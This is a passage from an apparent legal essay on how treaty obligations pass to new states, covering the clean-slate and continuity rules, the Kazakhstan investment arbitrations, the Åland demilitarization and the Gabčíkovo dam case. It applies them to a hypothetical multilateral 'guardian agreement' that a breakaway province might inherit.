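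A state that had an extradition treaty with Britain covering Tanganyika could therefore continue to use it in 1962. If neither government had arranged to keep the treaty by December 1963, Tanganyika would treat it as ended. Britain responded by writing to all UN members that it no longer had any rights or obligations for Tanganyika under the old treaties.

This method of applying treaties temporarily and then choosing among them became known as the Nyerere doctrine. Botswana and Lesotho copied Tanganyika's wording, Kenya and Malawi followed Uganda's version, and five more states followed Zambia's. The versions differed most on what would happen to a treaty if the new state made no decision about it.

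| Declaration | Period of review | Treaties left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika, 1961 | Two years for bilateral treaties; no fixed limit for multilateral ones | Bilateral treaties end, unless custom preserves them |
| Uganda, 1963 | To the end of 1963 for both kinds, with possible extensions | End, unless custom preserves them |
| Burundi, 1964 | Four years from independence in 1962, later extended by two | Bilateral treaties lapse |
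| Zambia, 1965 | No fixed limit | Presumed to continue until Zambia decides that they have lapsed |

In 1968, Nauru went further than Tanganyika had. It would regard every bilateral treaty as terminated unless Nauru and the other party had agreed to keep it, and it made no exception for customary international law.

None of these declarations could bind the other parties, as Article 9 confirms. The Commission found no practice giving a new state a right to apply a treaty even temporarily. It treated each declaration as a standing offer, which another state could accept expressly or by continuing to act on the treaty. Acceptance created a simple side agreement between the two states to apply the treaty for the time being. Articles 27 to 29 follow the same pattern but replace the single closing date with twelve months' notice.

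The method was a lot of work for a new civil service. Lesotho declared a two-year review in 1967 and had to ask for two more years in 1969. It said the extension was transitional and did not mean it had accepted any particular treaty. O'Connell estimated that a new state usually had around 500 pre-independence treaties, and reported that only Fiji, Tonga, the Bahamas and Papua New Guinea had reviewed all of theirs. When he advised Bangladesh after it separated from Pakistan in 1971, the government did not have a list of Pakistan's treaties. Collecting and examining them took three years, and by then the decisions no longer mattered.

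### O'Connell's case for presuming continuity

O'Connell, who had advised ten newly independent governments, thought the 1978 Convention rested on a myth: the delegates' belief that new states wanted to be rid of colonial treaties and older states wanted to preserve them. In his experience, the reverse was often true. He said he could document more cases of Western European governments refusing to continue treaties with new states than of new states refusing when others asked them. He did not publish a count, so his claim depends largely on his own files.

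His evidence from the courts is easier to assess. He knew of about a dozen recent succession cases, all concerning extradition. In most of them, the new state relied on the pre-independence treaty. In the rest, another country sought extradition from the new state, which agreed that the treaty was in force. Governments with few lawyers had a practical reason to behave this way, since keeping the old treaties was easier than replacing them.

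He also objected that the option in Article 17 let a new state impose treaty relations on other parties without asking them, which he thought contradicted the rule that treaties depend on mutual consent. This objection is weaker for most large treaties. The Commission noted that in many cases, probably most, the treaty itself allowed a new state to join by accession, so the existing parties had already accepted the possibility of new members. Article 17(3) also protects closed groups.

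The main reply to O'Connell is that a government can want to keep a treaty without having a duty to keep it. Ghana cited its devolution agreement as proof that it was willing to continue certain treaties with the United States, yet it reserved some freedom to negotiate over individual clauses. In 1974, Sweden's delegate said his country fully accepted a new state's right to decide whether the old treaties would bind it, but he thought several legal techniques could give effect to that right. One was to let certain treaties continue automatically and allow the new state to withdraw. Some members of the Commission had proposed this for humanitarian conventions and other universal treaties, but the Commission ran out of time to discuss it.

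O'Connell wanted something similar for treaties in general. All of them would remain in force for every kind of successor, and a state that disliked one could leave under the treaty's own withdrawal clause. He estimated that about 95 percent of treaties had such a clause, so a new state that wanted a clean slate could have one within a year. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already proposed a milder version for multilateral treaties. These treaties would be presumed to continue unless the new state declared otherwise within a reasonable time.

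The Commission preferred to make new states opt in, which it considered closer to modern practice and to the general law of treaties. A government that knows what it wants gets much the same result under either system, but one that does nothing stays outside the treaty under Article 16 and remains in it under O'Connell's proposal. The parties to a guardian agreement would have good reason to prefer his default, since a new government in its first months could easily fail to send a notice. Writing that default into the agreement would not be enough under the Convention, because Article 10 still requires the new state's written acceptance.

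O'Connell's proposal respects a new state's freedom only if the state can withdraw from the treaties it inherits. He conceded that the remaining 5 percent of treaties would stay controversial, and recalled that Papua New Guinea had refused to be bound by the Law of the Sea Conventions because states could not withdraw from them. A guardian agreement meant to last for generations might well have no withdrawal clause either. A former colony that inherited it automatically would then be permanently bound by a commitment it never made.

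## Separation, dissolution and union: when treaties are said to continue automatically

Under Article 34 of the 1978 Convention, when a province breaks away from its parent state, the parent's treaties remain in force for the new state from its first day, without any notice and whether or not the new state wants them. Under this rule, the guardian agreement would already bind the province when its first independent government took office. For most countries, though, the rule would apply only if it were customary law, and practice since 1989 only partly supports that.

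### The four articles

Article 34 covers both separation and dissolution. A treaty that applied to the old state's whole territory continues for every new state, while one that applied only to the part that became a new state continues for that state alone. Three other articles cover the state that remains after a separation, unions of states, and territory that passes from one existing state to another.

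| Article | Change | What happens to the treaties |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Separation or dissolution | The old state's treaties continue for each new state |
| 35 | The parent survives a separation | Its treaties continue for the land it has left, unless they concerned only the land it lost |
| 31 | Two or more states unite | Each state's treaties continue, but normally only for the land they covered before |
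| 15 | Land passes to another existing state | The old state's treaties stop applying there and the new state's treaties begin to apply |

The states concerned can agree to set aside the rules in Articles 31, 34 and 35. The rules also do not apply if applying a treaty would be incompatible with its object and purpose, or would radically change the conditions for its operation. Patrick Dumberry, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, traces this exception to Article 62 of the 1969 Convention, on fundamental changes of circumstances. In *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties* (2015), he expects the exception to succeed rarely, because a court would probably not accept the succession itself as a sufficient change. Article 15 contains a similar exception, but it limits only the extension of the successor state's treaties and does not keep the predecessor state's treaties in force.

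Lawyers call Article 15 the "moving treaty frontiers" rule, because each state's treaties move with its border. The rule was tested after China resumed sovereignty over Macao from Portugal in 1999. An investor, Sanum, later sued Laos under an investment treaty between China and Laos, and in December 2013 the arbitrators held that the treaty extended to Macao. They accepted that a treaty written for two planned economies might not suit a capitalist one, but found no such problem with this one. A Singapore court disagreed in 2015, but the country's Court of Appeal restored the arbitrators' conclusion in 2016.

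Articles 15 and 31 would both create gaps in the territory a guardian agreement covers. Under Article 15, if a party transferred an island to a state outside the agreement, the agreement would presumably stop applying there. Under Article 31, if a party united with an outside state, the agreement would continue only in the territory it already covered. The united state could usually extend a multilateral treaty to all its territory by giving notice, but it would have no duty to do so.

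### How seceding provinces lost the clean slate

The International Law Commission first proposed, in its 1972 draft, that treaties would continue when a state dissolved, but that a state formed by secession would be treated like a newly independent state, meaning a former colony. According to Dumberry, the main reasons were that secession often happens amid political tension and violence, and that the Commission presumed the breakaway territory had taken no part in making the old state's treaties. Some members also thought that past practice favoured a clean slate.

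In 1974 the Commission changed its mind. It conceded that dissolution and secession might differ in theory, but saw no reason why the new states should be in different positions. It therefore wrote a single article that applied continuity to both, except when a secession took place in circumstances essentially like those in which a colony becomes independent. According to Dumberry, the question had become whether the territory had effectively taken part in making the treaties and so could be said to have consented to them.

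This explains much of the difference between a province and a colony. International law generally does not regard a colony as part of the state that administers it, so a colony that becomes independent has not seceded. A province is part of the state, and its people may have voted for the parliament that approved the treaties. The argument is convincing for a constituent republic that had a real share in making the federation's treaties, but much weaker for a region whose people the central government excluded from politics, or whose representatives the majority always outvoted.

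The 1974 exception would have covered such a region, but the 1978 conference removed it after representatives of developing states criticized it for appearing to favour secessionist movements. Article 34's continuity rule therefore covers every secession, including those that most resemble decolonization. To escape a guardian agreement, a province would have to show that it had legally been a dependent territory, not just that it had been treated like a colony.

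The Commission acknowledged in its reports that earlier practice on secession supported the clean slate. Many scholars therefore regard this part of Article 34 as a proposal for new law. Judge Kreća of the International Court of Justice took the same view in a 1996 dissent, and Dumberry agrees. In the 1997 Gabčíkovo case, the court did not decide whether Article 34 reflects custom.

### What new states have done since 1989

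The wording of a new state's declarations and the way it joined multilateral treaties are evidence of whether it thought the old treaties already bound it. A notification of succession takes effect from the date of independence. Accession suggests that the state did not already consider itself a party, since it would then have had no reason to accede.

| New state | What it declared or did | What others accepted | How it acted |
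|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic and Slovakia, 1993 | Each told the UN that Czechoslovakia's multilateral treaties bound it from 1 January 1993 | The UN listed both as parties from that date; talks kept almost all Czech bilateral treaties in force | As already bound |
| Slovenia, 1991 | Accepted continuity in principle, but examined each treaty | The UN listed it as a party from independence; responses on bilateral treaties varied | Partly as bound, partly as choosing |
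| Croatia, 1991 | Told the UN it had decided to be considered a party to listed treaties | The same as for Slovenia | As choosing |
| Soviet republics other than Russia and the Baltic states, 1991 | Promised to honour Soviet treaties, subject to their own constitutions | Depositaries often registered them as new parties; bilateral partners negotiated | Mostly as choosing |
| Montenegro, 2006 | Told the UN it had decided to succeed to a list of treaties | The UN listed it as a party from 3 June 2006 | As choosing, with effect from independence |
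| South Sudan, 2011 | Succeeded to the landmine ban in 2011, but acceded to the Geneva Conventions in 2013 | Depositaries registered it in both ways | As choosing |

The Czech Republic and Slovakia come closest to the conduct that Article 34 describes. Both said their position followed from international law, and both later joined the 1978 Convention. But the Czech Republic still negotiated with all its partners about bilateral treaties, and Dumberry notes that Austria generally favoured a clean slate. Almost all the Czech treaties survived, but this is weak evidence of a duty to continue them, because governments that thought they were free to choose could have reached the same result.

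Slovenia told the UN in 1992 that, as a republic within Yugoslavia, it had agreed to the ratification of Yugoslav treaties under the federal constitution. This was also the Commission's reason for continuity. But Slovenia said that some treaties might have lapsed or become outdated, and it reviewed 55 multilateral treaties before confirming that they bound it. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Macedonia also joined many multilateral treaties by notifying succession.

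The Soviet republics made the broadest promise to continue treaties, but their later conduct was the least consistent with what they had promised. In December 1991 the founding agreement of the Commonwealth of Independent States committed its members to the Soviet Union's treaty obligations. A Council of Europe draft report on state practice (1998) notes that a declaration two weeks later added the condition that each member would fulfil them in accordance with its own constitution. A state that already considers itself bound cannot normally use its constitution to limit the obligation. Kazakhstan acceded to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1994, although the Soviet Union had been a party for thirty years.

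Montenegro and South Sudan are important cases because both became independent after the 1978 Convention had entered into force. Each separated from a state that continued to exist, as in the province's case. Montenegro said it was succeeding to treaties and accepted responsibility under them from the day of independence, but it described this as its own decision and attached a list of the treaties. South Sudan joined different treaties by different routes, which is hard to explain if all of Sudan's treaties had passed to it in July 2011.

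A supporter of Article 34 could answer that a notice may be only paperwork, sent to keep the depositary's records straight. This is a fair reading of the Czech and Slovak letters, but it does not explain the accessions.

### German unification as a test of Article 31

Germany became one state on 3 October 1990, when the East German federal states joined the Federal Republic. Under Article 31, the treaties of both countries would have continued, with East Germany's still applying in the east, but the two governments agreed on a different arrangement. According to the Council of Europe, Article 11 of their Unification Treaty basically continued West Germany's treaties. Article 12 provided for consultations with East Germany's treaty partners about the future of its treaties. Germany later announced that most of them had lapsed.

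The result looks more like Article 15, with West Germany's treaties extended to its new eastern border. One could defend Article 31 by arguing that West Germany absorbed East Germany, so no true union took place. But the Commission had meant its article on unions to cover the merger of one state into another, even where the second kept its legal personality. The Convention did not apply to German unification, so Germany broke no rule, but its conduct is poor evidence that Article 31 reflects customary law.

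By contrast, when North and South Yemen united in May 1990, they told the UN that the new republic should count as a party to any treaty either state had joined, from the date the first of the two joined. This was broader than Article 31, which would normally have confined each treaty to the territory it already covered.

The German example would worry the parties to a guardian agreement more. If a large state outside the agreement absorbed a small party and followed that example, it would consult the other parties about the small state's membership, and it would have most of the bargaining power.

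### Dumberry's objection for bilateral treaties

Article 34 treats bilateral and multilateral treaties alike. Dumberry considers this a mistake that almost nobody noticed. He starts from the rules for former colonies, under which a bilateral treaty survives only if both the new state and the other party agree. The Commission chose that rule because a bilateral treaty depends heavily on who the other party is. Self-determination, the political reason for the clean slate, had little influence on that choice.

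Suppose Austria has a trade treaty with a large federation, and a small, poor republic leaves the federation. Austria may have made concessions to gain access to a large market, so its agreement with the federation does not show that it would offer the republic the same terms. Austria's treaty with the federation also continues under Article 35, so a treaty with the republic on the same terms would be a second treaty. Dumberry sees no reason why Austria's consent should matter if the republic was a colony but not if it was a province.

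He also finds evidence that the rule came about by accident. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's early reports on the subject, set out the importance of consent in a section on new states in general. In 1972 the Commission moved those passages into its new section on former colonies and did not repeat them for secession and dissolution. Its later discussion of what became Article 34 barely mentions bilateral treaties. Dumberry infers that the Commission had multilateral treaties in mind and did not realize the rule would also cover bilateral ones.

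The Commission might have assumed that a reluctant state could always invoke the exception for radically changed conditions. It had once remarked that territorial change might alter conditions that radically "in most, if not all, cases" of succession. Dumberry considers this explanation but finds little support for it in practice. In the 1990s, Austria and the Czech Republic's other partners negotiated instead of invoking the exception.

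Dumberry's argument is strongest where the other party objects, as Austria does in the example. It is weaker where the new state wants to leave a treaty that the other party wants to keep, because the other party clearly consents. The new state still never agreed to the treaty, but that objection applies to multilateral treaties too. The arbitrators in the Macao dispute thought it "excessive" to treat every bilateral treaty as too personal to survive a succession, and preferred to examine each case.

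### The case for a presumption in multilateral treaties

Dumberry's objection is much weaker when a treaty has 150 parties. In 2013, he and Daniel Turp described an emerging presumption that multilateral treaties continue after a secession. His 2015 article repeats some of the reasons for treating multilateral treaties differently from bilateral ones. A multilateral treaty usually protects a general interest, so exactly who belongs to it matters less. A former colony's right to join rests on the treaty's link to the territory, which does not depend on the identity of any one partner. The other parties also have an interest in stable treaties, and a sudden gap in the territory a treaty covers would disturb that stability.

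State practice gives the presumption some support. Montenegro and the Yugoslav republics succeeded to many multilateral treaties and accepted that they had been bound since independence. Dumberry says scholars generally accept that, in practice, multilateral treaties continue after a state dissolves. The evidence on secession is more mixed.

A presumption of continuity would let a new state opt out, as the International Law Association's earlier proposal did, so it would matter mainly when the state said nothing. Practice offers the least guidance on this situation, because depositaries do not normally list a silent state as a party.

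More state practice might not settle the question. The Council of Europe, which collected material from sixteen member states, notes the argument that successions are too diverse to support useful general rules. In March 1990 the Dutch government asked parliament to approve the 1978 Convention, calling the subject "not really urgent". It withdrew the bill in December 1994, while the European successions were still under way, because it thought the text had lost its value for codifying and developing the law.

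The International Law Commission met the same difficulty in a later project, begun in 2017, on whether a successor state inherits claims and liabilities arising from its predecessor's breaches of international law. The available practice was scarce and varied, and consisted mostly of special agreements. In 2022 the Commission switched from writing draft articles to writing non-binding guidelines. It did not appoint anyone else to lead the topic after Pavel Šturma, the member in charge, left the Commission. In 2024 it decided to end the project with a working group's report rather than a finished set of rules.

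### Did Kazakhstan inherit the Soviet Union's treaty with Canada?

Without a settled rule, lawyers have to look for consent in whatever the governments wrote to each other. Two arbitrations against Kazakhstan show how uncertain this can be. Both concerned an investment treaty between Canada and the Soviet Union, signed in November 1989 and in force from June 1991, six months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The treaty allowed a Canadian investor to take the host state to arbitration. Canada and Kazakhstan never formally agreed to continue it.

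World Wide Minerals, a Canadian mining company, took over management of a Kazakh uranium plant in 1996. It brought a claim under the treaty in 2013, after the investment failed. The arbitrators decided that they could hear the case because Kazakhstan had succeeded to the treaty by implied agreement. Kazakhstan later produced new evidence and asked the High Court in London for permission to challenge that decision after the deadline, but the judge refused. According to the CIS Arbitration Forum's *London High Court*, he thought the evidence was arguable, but that after so much delay and expense it would have needed to be "a game-changer".

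A second Canadian company, Gold Pool, began arbitration against Kazakhstan in March 2016, claiming that the state had deprived it of an investment in 1997 and caused a loss of more than $900 million. According to Kazakhstan's account on italaw, it prepared its defence by searching its archives for diplomatic notes and official correspondence. Kazakhstan won this time. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2020), the three arbitrators found that Kazakhstan had not succeeded to the treaty, that the treaty was not in force between Kazakhstan and Canada, and that they had no jurisdiction.

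Gold Pool asked the High Court to set the award aside. English law required the court to decide jurisdiction afresh, giving no weight to the arbitrators' conclusions. Baker (2021), in *Gold Pool JV Limited v The Republic of Kazakhstan*, found for the company. Both parties accepted that a treaty continues for a new state only if that state and its treaty partner agree to continue it, expressly or by implication. The judge and the arbitrators all applied this rule, but they interpreted three documents differently.

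- **The 1992 declaration.** Ministers from both countries resolved to develop their economic cooperation "in accordance with" the investment treaty and a Soviet-era tax treaty. The arbitrators found this ambiguous. Baker thought it made sense only if both governments took it for granted that the treaties applied.
- **The 1994 exchange of notes.** A Kazakh deputy foreign minister had told a Canadian diplomat that the Soviet treaties no longer had legal force. Canada asked for clarification, and Kazakhstan replied by confirming a draft text under which those treaties remained in force until the two states made other arrangements. The final version of that text left the sentence out, which counted against succession for the arbitrators. Baker treated the reply as an official answer to a direct question, whatever happened to the draft afterwards.
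- **The 1995 trade agreement.** Its preamble referred to the investment treaty. The arbitrators considered this "indicative of succession" but not conclusive. Baker read it as recognition that the treaty was in force.

Baker held that the 1992 declaration was enough alone and that the later documents confirmed it. His standard was fairly strict, since words that could reasonably have meant something else would not have counted as an agreement. But he excluded much of the evidence the arbitrators had considered, including internal opinions that neither government had shared with the other, and events after 1995. In 1998, for example, Canada's trade minister wrote to the chairman of Gold Pool's parent company that the treaty had "no application in Kazakhstan", but Baker said the minister was wrong.

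He set the award aside and sent the case back to the arbitrators to decide Gold Pool's claim. The ruling supports the first tribunal's view on succession, though it does not bind arbitrators sitting elsewhere. English courts have also twice set aside damages awards to World Wide Minerals of $13.7 million plus interest, most recently in February 2025. *Procedural Fidelity or Fatal Flaw* (Tandon, 2025) explains that the second ruling concerned whether Kazakhstan's treaty breaches had caused the loss, not succession.

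Neither company's victory supports Article 34. A Canadian government department had written in April 1994 that international law bound Kazakhstan as a successor state, even without a clause confirming it. Gold Pool chose not to make that argument in court. Kazakhstan's 1993 constitution applied Soviet treaties only where they did not conflict with Kazakh law, and Baker agreed that this was inconsistent with accepting automatic succession. Yet Kazakhstan did not treat all Soviet treaties as lapsed. In 1995 it gave notice to terminate the Soviet tax treaty with Canada under the treaty's own termination clause, as a party would.

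On Baker's reasoning, a new state could accept a treaty without announcing it. If the province's first government signed a joint statement promising to cooperate "in accordance with" the guardian agreement, other parties might later cite the statement as consent. Their case would be harder to make than Gold Pool's, because a multilateral treaty normally has a depositary who expects a specific notice, and a statement made to one party need not bind the new state to the other 149 parties. If the province had said nothing, they would have to rely on Article 34 or on a presumption that practice has not firmly established.

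## Treaties that stay with the territory

A few treaty obligations bind a new state from its first day, without notice or consent, because they concern the land itself. This holds whether the territory was a colony or a province. Articles 11 and 12 of the 1978 Convention, the main exception to the clean-slate rule, protect boundaries and certain rights and duties over the use of territory. Zimmermann and Devaney find support for both articles in court rulings and state practice, so the rules also apply to states that never joined the Convention.

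Both articles use the same cautious wording in the United Nations text, that a succession "does not as such affect" the boundary or the territorial regime, so a new state cannot drop the obligation just because it is new. It can still argue that the treaty was invalid or has ended for some other reason, and Article 14 expressly leaves questions of validity open.

### Boundaries

Article 11 covers boundaries established by treaty and the rights and duties that make up a boundary's regime. The border between British Somaliland and Ethiopia had such a regime. In 1897 Britain and Ethiopia agreed on a line that cut some Somali tribes off from their grazing grounds, and letters attached to the treaty let the tribes cross it. A 1954 agreement confirmed the line and the grazing rights, and added a special arrangement for administering them. Shortly before independence in 1960, the British prime minister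 told Parliament that the line and the grazing rights would continue, but that the special arrangement, which depended on British administration, would lapse. Ethiopia took the same view.

Somalia refused to recognize the 1897 treaty because foreign powers had made it without the Somali people's consent. In its commentary, the International Law Commission treated this as a challenge to the treaty's validity, not as a claim to a clean slate. Article 11 does not rule out such a challenge.

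Most African governments accepted the colonial borders, although they disliked them. The Organization of African Unity pledged in Cairo in 1964 that its members would respect the borders they had at independence, with reservations only from Somalia and Morocco. Tanzania, which had claimed the freedom to drop most of Britain's treaties, insisted that treaty boundaries remained in force. Letting those boundaries lapse would have put much of the continent's map in doubt. Article 62 of the 1969 Convention reflects a similar worry. It prevents a state from relying on a fundamental change of circumstances to end a treaty that establishes a boundary.

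Afghanistan used the clean-slate argument against Pakistan, claiming that a state created in 1947 could not inherit Britain's rights under the 1921 treaty that had defined the border between Afghanistan and British India. The British Foreign Office was advised that the clauses fixing the border had already taken effect, so the border would remain whatever happened to the treaty. The Commission drafted Articles 11 and 12 along the same lines. They protect the boundary or regime that a treaty created, and do not mention succession to the treaty itself.

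### The test for other uses of land

Article 12 has three requirements. The treaty must give someone a right to use territory, or restrict how its owner may use it. The right or restriction must benefit another state's territory, a group of states, or all states. And it must be "considered as attaching" to the territory, so that it does not depend on which state owns the territory.

The customs zone at St Gingolph, on the border between Switzerland and Savoy, meets all three. Switzerland claimed that a treaty of 1816 required the Kingdom of Sardinia, which then ruled Savoy, to keep its customs posts back from the border there. Sardinia eventually agreed and withdrew them. France acquired Savoy in 1860 and later disputed the zones with Switzerland. In 1930 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's court, stated that France had to respect the arrangement because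 it had succeeded Sardinia as sovereign of the territory. The Commission thought this was perhaps the strongest judicial support for the rule.

Article 12(1) covers treaties that benefit another state's territory, and it requires the duty to attach to one territory and the right to another. Article 12(2) covers treaties that benefit a group of states or all states, and it requires only the duty to attach to a territory. A ban on fortifying an island for the sake of general peace can therefore qualify under Article 12(2), even though no matching right attaches to any particular neighbouring territory.

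The Commission took "territory" to include water and airspace as well as land, but meant the category to be narrow. For example, it found too little evidence to include treaties that let foreigners own land. It admitted that neither the precedents nor the scholarly writing gave clear criteria for deciding when an obligation attaches to territory, and Article 12 does not supply any. The phrase "considered as attaching" leaves open whether the treaty's makers, its present parties or a court must consider the obligation attached.

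### The Åland Islands

Åland is a group of islands in the Baltic Sea between Sweden and Finland. Russia took Finland and the islands from Sweden in 1809 and began building a fortress on Åland. British and French forces bombarded it during the Crimean War. In the peace settlement of 1856, Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify the islands or keep any military or naval base on them.

Finland declared its independence from Russia in December 1917, while the islanders were voting to join Sweden. Britain brought the dispute to the League of Nations in June 1920. Finland protested that the dispute was a domestic matter, according to Aarhus University, but the League's Council rejected the objection on the advice of three jurists. The jurists also considered whether Russia's promise of 1856 still held, and whether it bound Finland, which had not existed as a state when Russia made it.

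Their report, which the League of Nations published in October 1920, found that the promise had survived the First World War. Britain, France and Russia had fought on the same side, so the war could not have cancelled a treaty between them. Russia had begun fortifying the islands in late 1914, but had assured Sweden that the works were only for the duration of the war.

Sweden argued that the promise bound Finland as a *servitude*, a burden that stays with land when it changes hands, like a right of way across a field. The jurists doubted this, because international law did not generally recognize servitudes in the strict sense, and an arbitration over the North Atlantic fisheries had rejected the idea in 1910. A servitude also needs a second piece of land that benefits from it. Sweden was the obvious candidate, but it was not a party to the 1856 agreement and was not mentioned in it.

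The jurists relied instead on the purpose of the promise. Because the islands were strategically important, the powers had demanded their demilitarization in the interest of Europe as a whole and made it part of a general peace. The jurists held that Finland "cannot escape from the obligations imposed upon it by such a settlement" by becoming independent. They added that states recognize a new state on the condition that it will respect international settlements concerning its territory.

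This reasoning fits what later became Article 12(2), but it was never enforced against an unwilling Finland. In June 1921 the League decided that the islands belonged to Finland. Finland was bound by its own consent from that October, when it signed a new convention that kept the ban on fortifications and also required the islands to stay out of any war.

The restrictions on Åland still apply, although Finland is now in NATO. nordics.info's *The Legal Basis of Åland’s Demilitarization and Neutralization* reports that both Finland and the alliance accepted them while Finland was joining. Russia keeps a consulate on the islands under a 1940 treaty between Finland and the Soviet Union, which gave Moscow the right to supervise the demilitarization. According to Defence24's *Russian consul to leave Åland. Finland debates closing Moscow's Baltic outpost*, the Finnish foreign ministry looked for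 a way out of the relevant provisions in 2023 and found none that was legally certain. In a March 2026 survey of islanders, 59 percent wanted the consulate closed, but 73 percent wanted to keep the islands demilitarized.

### The dam treaty that Slovakia inherited

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build and jointly operate a system of dams and locks on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work and, in May 1992, gave notice that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own territory and, in October 1992, diverted 80 to 90 percent of the river's water through it. About two months later, Czechoslovakia dissolved, and its part of the project passed to Slovakia.

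In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary's notice of termination had not ended the treaty. Hungary also argued that one of the two parties had disappeared, and that a bilateral treaty passes to a successor only if the successor and the remaining party agree. Hungary had never agreed, and it described the treaty as a joint investment, not an arrangement attached to land. Slovakia relied on Article 34 and argued that the treaty was in any case territorial.

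The court left Article 34 aside and decided the point under Article 12. The treaty was a joint investment, but its main element was a large, indivisible set of structures on specific parts of both countries' territory. It also moved the main international shipping lane into a new canal, which affected other users of the Danube, and it expressly protected navigation by other states. The court concluded that the treaty had created a territorial regime and had bound Slovakia since 1 January 1993.

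Hungary could point out that Article 12 protects rights and obligations but does not mention the treaty that created them. The court conceded that this wording seemed to favour Hungary, but explained that it was chosen because many treaties that had set up boundaries or territorial regimes were no longer in force. A treaty that was still in force would itself bind the successor.

That explanation considerably widens what a successor can inherit. The court treated the whole 1977 treaty as binding on Slovakia, including its provisions for joint ownership of the main works and an equal share of the benefits. On a narrower reading, Slovakia might have inherited only the rules about the river and the land beside it. The court did not require the two states to carry out every part of the original plan, however. The second dam, at Nagymaros, no longer had any purpose, and the court told them to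 negotiate a solution that met the treaty's aims and current environmental standards.

The judgment is the main authority for treating Article 12 as customary law, but the court discussed the point only briefly. It cited the Commission's commentary and noted that neither side disagreed. It also stated that the 1978 conference had adopted the Commission's draft of Article 12 unchanged, but the conference had added a third paragraph, on military bases. The judgment is therefore weak evidence that the third paragraph reflects customary law.

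The case also differs from most disputes about inherited burdens because the new state wanted the treaty and the old neighbour did not. Before 1977, Slovakia's government had passed resolutions to prepare for the project, and it took a leading part in the later negotiations. The court mentioned this but did not need to decide whether it had any legal effect. A new state that resisted a treaty made without it would be a harder test.

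### The Nile and the limits of colonial authority

Tanganyika's dispute with Egypt came closer to that test. In 1929 Britain had promised Egypt that nobody would build irrigation or power works on the Nile, its branches or its source lakes without Egypt's agreement if the works would harm Egypt by reducing the water, delaying it or lowering its level. The promise covered Sudan and territories under British administration, including Tanganyika, Kenya and Uganda, which border Lake Victoria.

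The agreement looks like a territorial regime. It restricts what the upstream territories may do with their water, benefits Egypt's land, and would serve its purpose only if it lasted through changes of government and sovereignty. Tanganyika nevertheless held that the agreement did not bind it. It considered a permanent duty to ask Egypt's permission before using Lake Victoria incompatible with independence, and offered to negotiate a fair division of the water. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, replied that the 1929 agreement remained valid until a new one replaced it.

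Tanganyika's declaration at independence, the first under the Nyerere doctrine, had made an exception for treaties that remained in force under customary law. The dispute was therefore about whether customary law protected this agreement. Sudan took a middle position, accepting the uses of the river that Egypt had already established but refusing to let the agreement restrict future development.

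Tanganyika made a more precise argument in a dispute over its ports. After the First World War, Britain and Belgium each governed part of the former German East Africa under League of Nations mandates. The division cut the Belgian territories off from their natural outlet to the sea, so in 1921 Britain leased port sites at Dar es Salaam and Kigoma to Belgium forever, for one franc a year. Nyerere told his parliament that a power whose rights in Tanganyika were temporary could not bind the country permanently.

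Congo, Rwanda and Burundi claimed to have inherited Belgium's side of the lease. All three later agreed to negotiate new terms, and when the Commission wrote in 1974, the ports were still operating as before. The Commission took no side, but thought Nyerere's argument deserved serious attention. It also noted that by attacking Britain's power to make the grant, Tanganyika seemed to accept that a valid grant of this kind would have bound it.

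If a state can hand over only what it owns, a buyer or successor takes the land with its burdens, as France did in Savoy. But by the same reasoning, a trustee or colonial power may never have had the authority to create a permanent burden. Article 12 does not settle whether it had that authority, because that is a question about the treaty's validity. A province that had been an ordinary part of its parent state would find it much harder to argue that the parent lacked the authority.

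The 1929 agreement has become less important to the Nile dispute. In October 2024 a new framework agreement, based on equitable use of the river, entered into force among six upstream states, including Tanzania and Uganda. Egypt and Sudan did not join it. Ethiopia opened the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025, over Egypt's objections and without a binding agreement on how to operate it.

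Ethiopia was not under British administration in 1929, so Britain's promise never covered its territory. Egypt has also relied on a 1902 treaty in which Ethiopia's emperor promised Britain not to block the Blue Nile without the agreement of Britain and the government of Sudan. Ethiopia made that promise itself and still exists, so it cannot claim a clean slate. It disputes the treaty on other grounds. Whether Egypt can claim a benefit that the text gave to Britain and Sudan is a separate question.

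### Military bases and natural resources

Article 12(3) excludes treaty obligations to accept foreign military bases. The conference added this exclusion to the Commission's draft, but the Commission had already identified two reasons for treating bases differently. Colonial powers had granted many of them before the people of the territory could decide for themselves, and military agreements are personal and political because they depend on who a state's allies are.

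Both reasons applied to the bases in the West Indies that Britain leased to the United States in 1941 for 99 years. As the islands approached independence, the West Indies Federation maintained that it should be free to choose its own alliances and decide which foreign bases to allow. The United States accepted that insisting on the old terms would expose it to criticism, so the future of the bases had to be negotiated. Morocco objected similarly to bases that France had granted the United States in 1950 without consulting Morocco, which was then a French protectorate.

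The exclusion only takes bases out of Article 12. It does not end base agreements, and the other rules on succession still apply to them. A former colony could still refuse to continue such an agreement, whereas Article 34, if it applied, would normally bind a breakaway province to it. If a new state regarded a guardian AI's facilities as a foreign base, it might argue that the exclusion covers them too.

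Article 12(3) also treats a duty to host foreign forces differently from a duty to keep forces out. Under Article 12, the ban on fortifying Åland could pass to a state that took over the islands, but a treaty duty to accept a foreign garrison there could not. Both duties limit what the new state may do with its land, but hosting a garrison could also draw it into another country's wars.

Article 13 protects the principle that every people and every state has permanent sovereignty over its natural wealth and resources. A new state could cite it against an inherited treaty that gave outsiders lasting control of its minerals or water. It is uncertain how much this would achieve, because the article only preserves what the principle already required. It does not cancel territorial regimes, and it contains no rule for cases where a regime conflicts with the principle.

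Sovereignty over resources is hard to apply to rivers because several peoples can claim the same water. Egypt, for example, depends on the river that flows out of Lake Victoria, which Tanganyika could have described as its own resource. In the Danube case, the court held that Czechoslovakia had wrongly taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share. A state's sovereignty over its resources therefore does not entitle it to disregard its neighbours' share of a river, even if it inherited no treaty about that river.

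### Can a treaty create a status valid against every state?

Some lawyers go further than Article 12 and argue that certain treaties create an *objective regime*, a legal status for a place that every state must respect, including states that never joined the treaty. The usual examples are demilitarized zones, neutral territories and international waterways. The Åland jurists came close to this theory when they based Finland's duty on the interest of Europe. They also thought Sweden could insist on the ban, although it had never been a party to the treaty.

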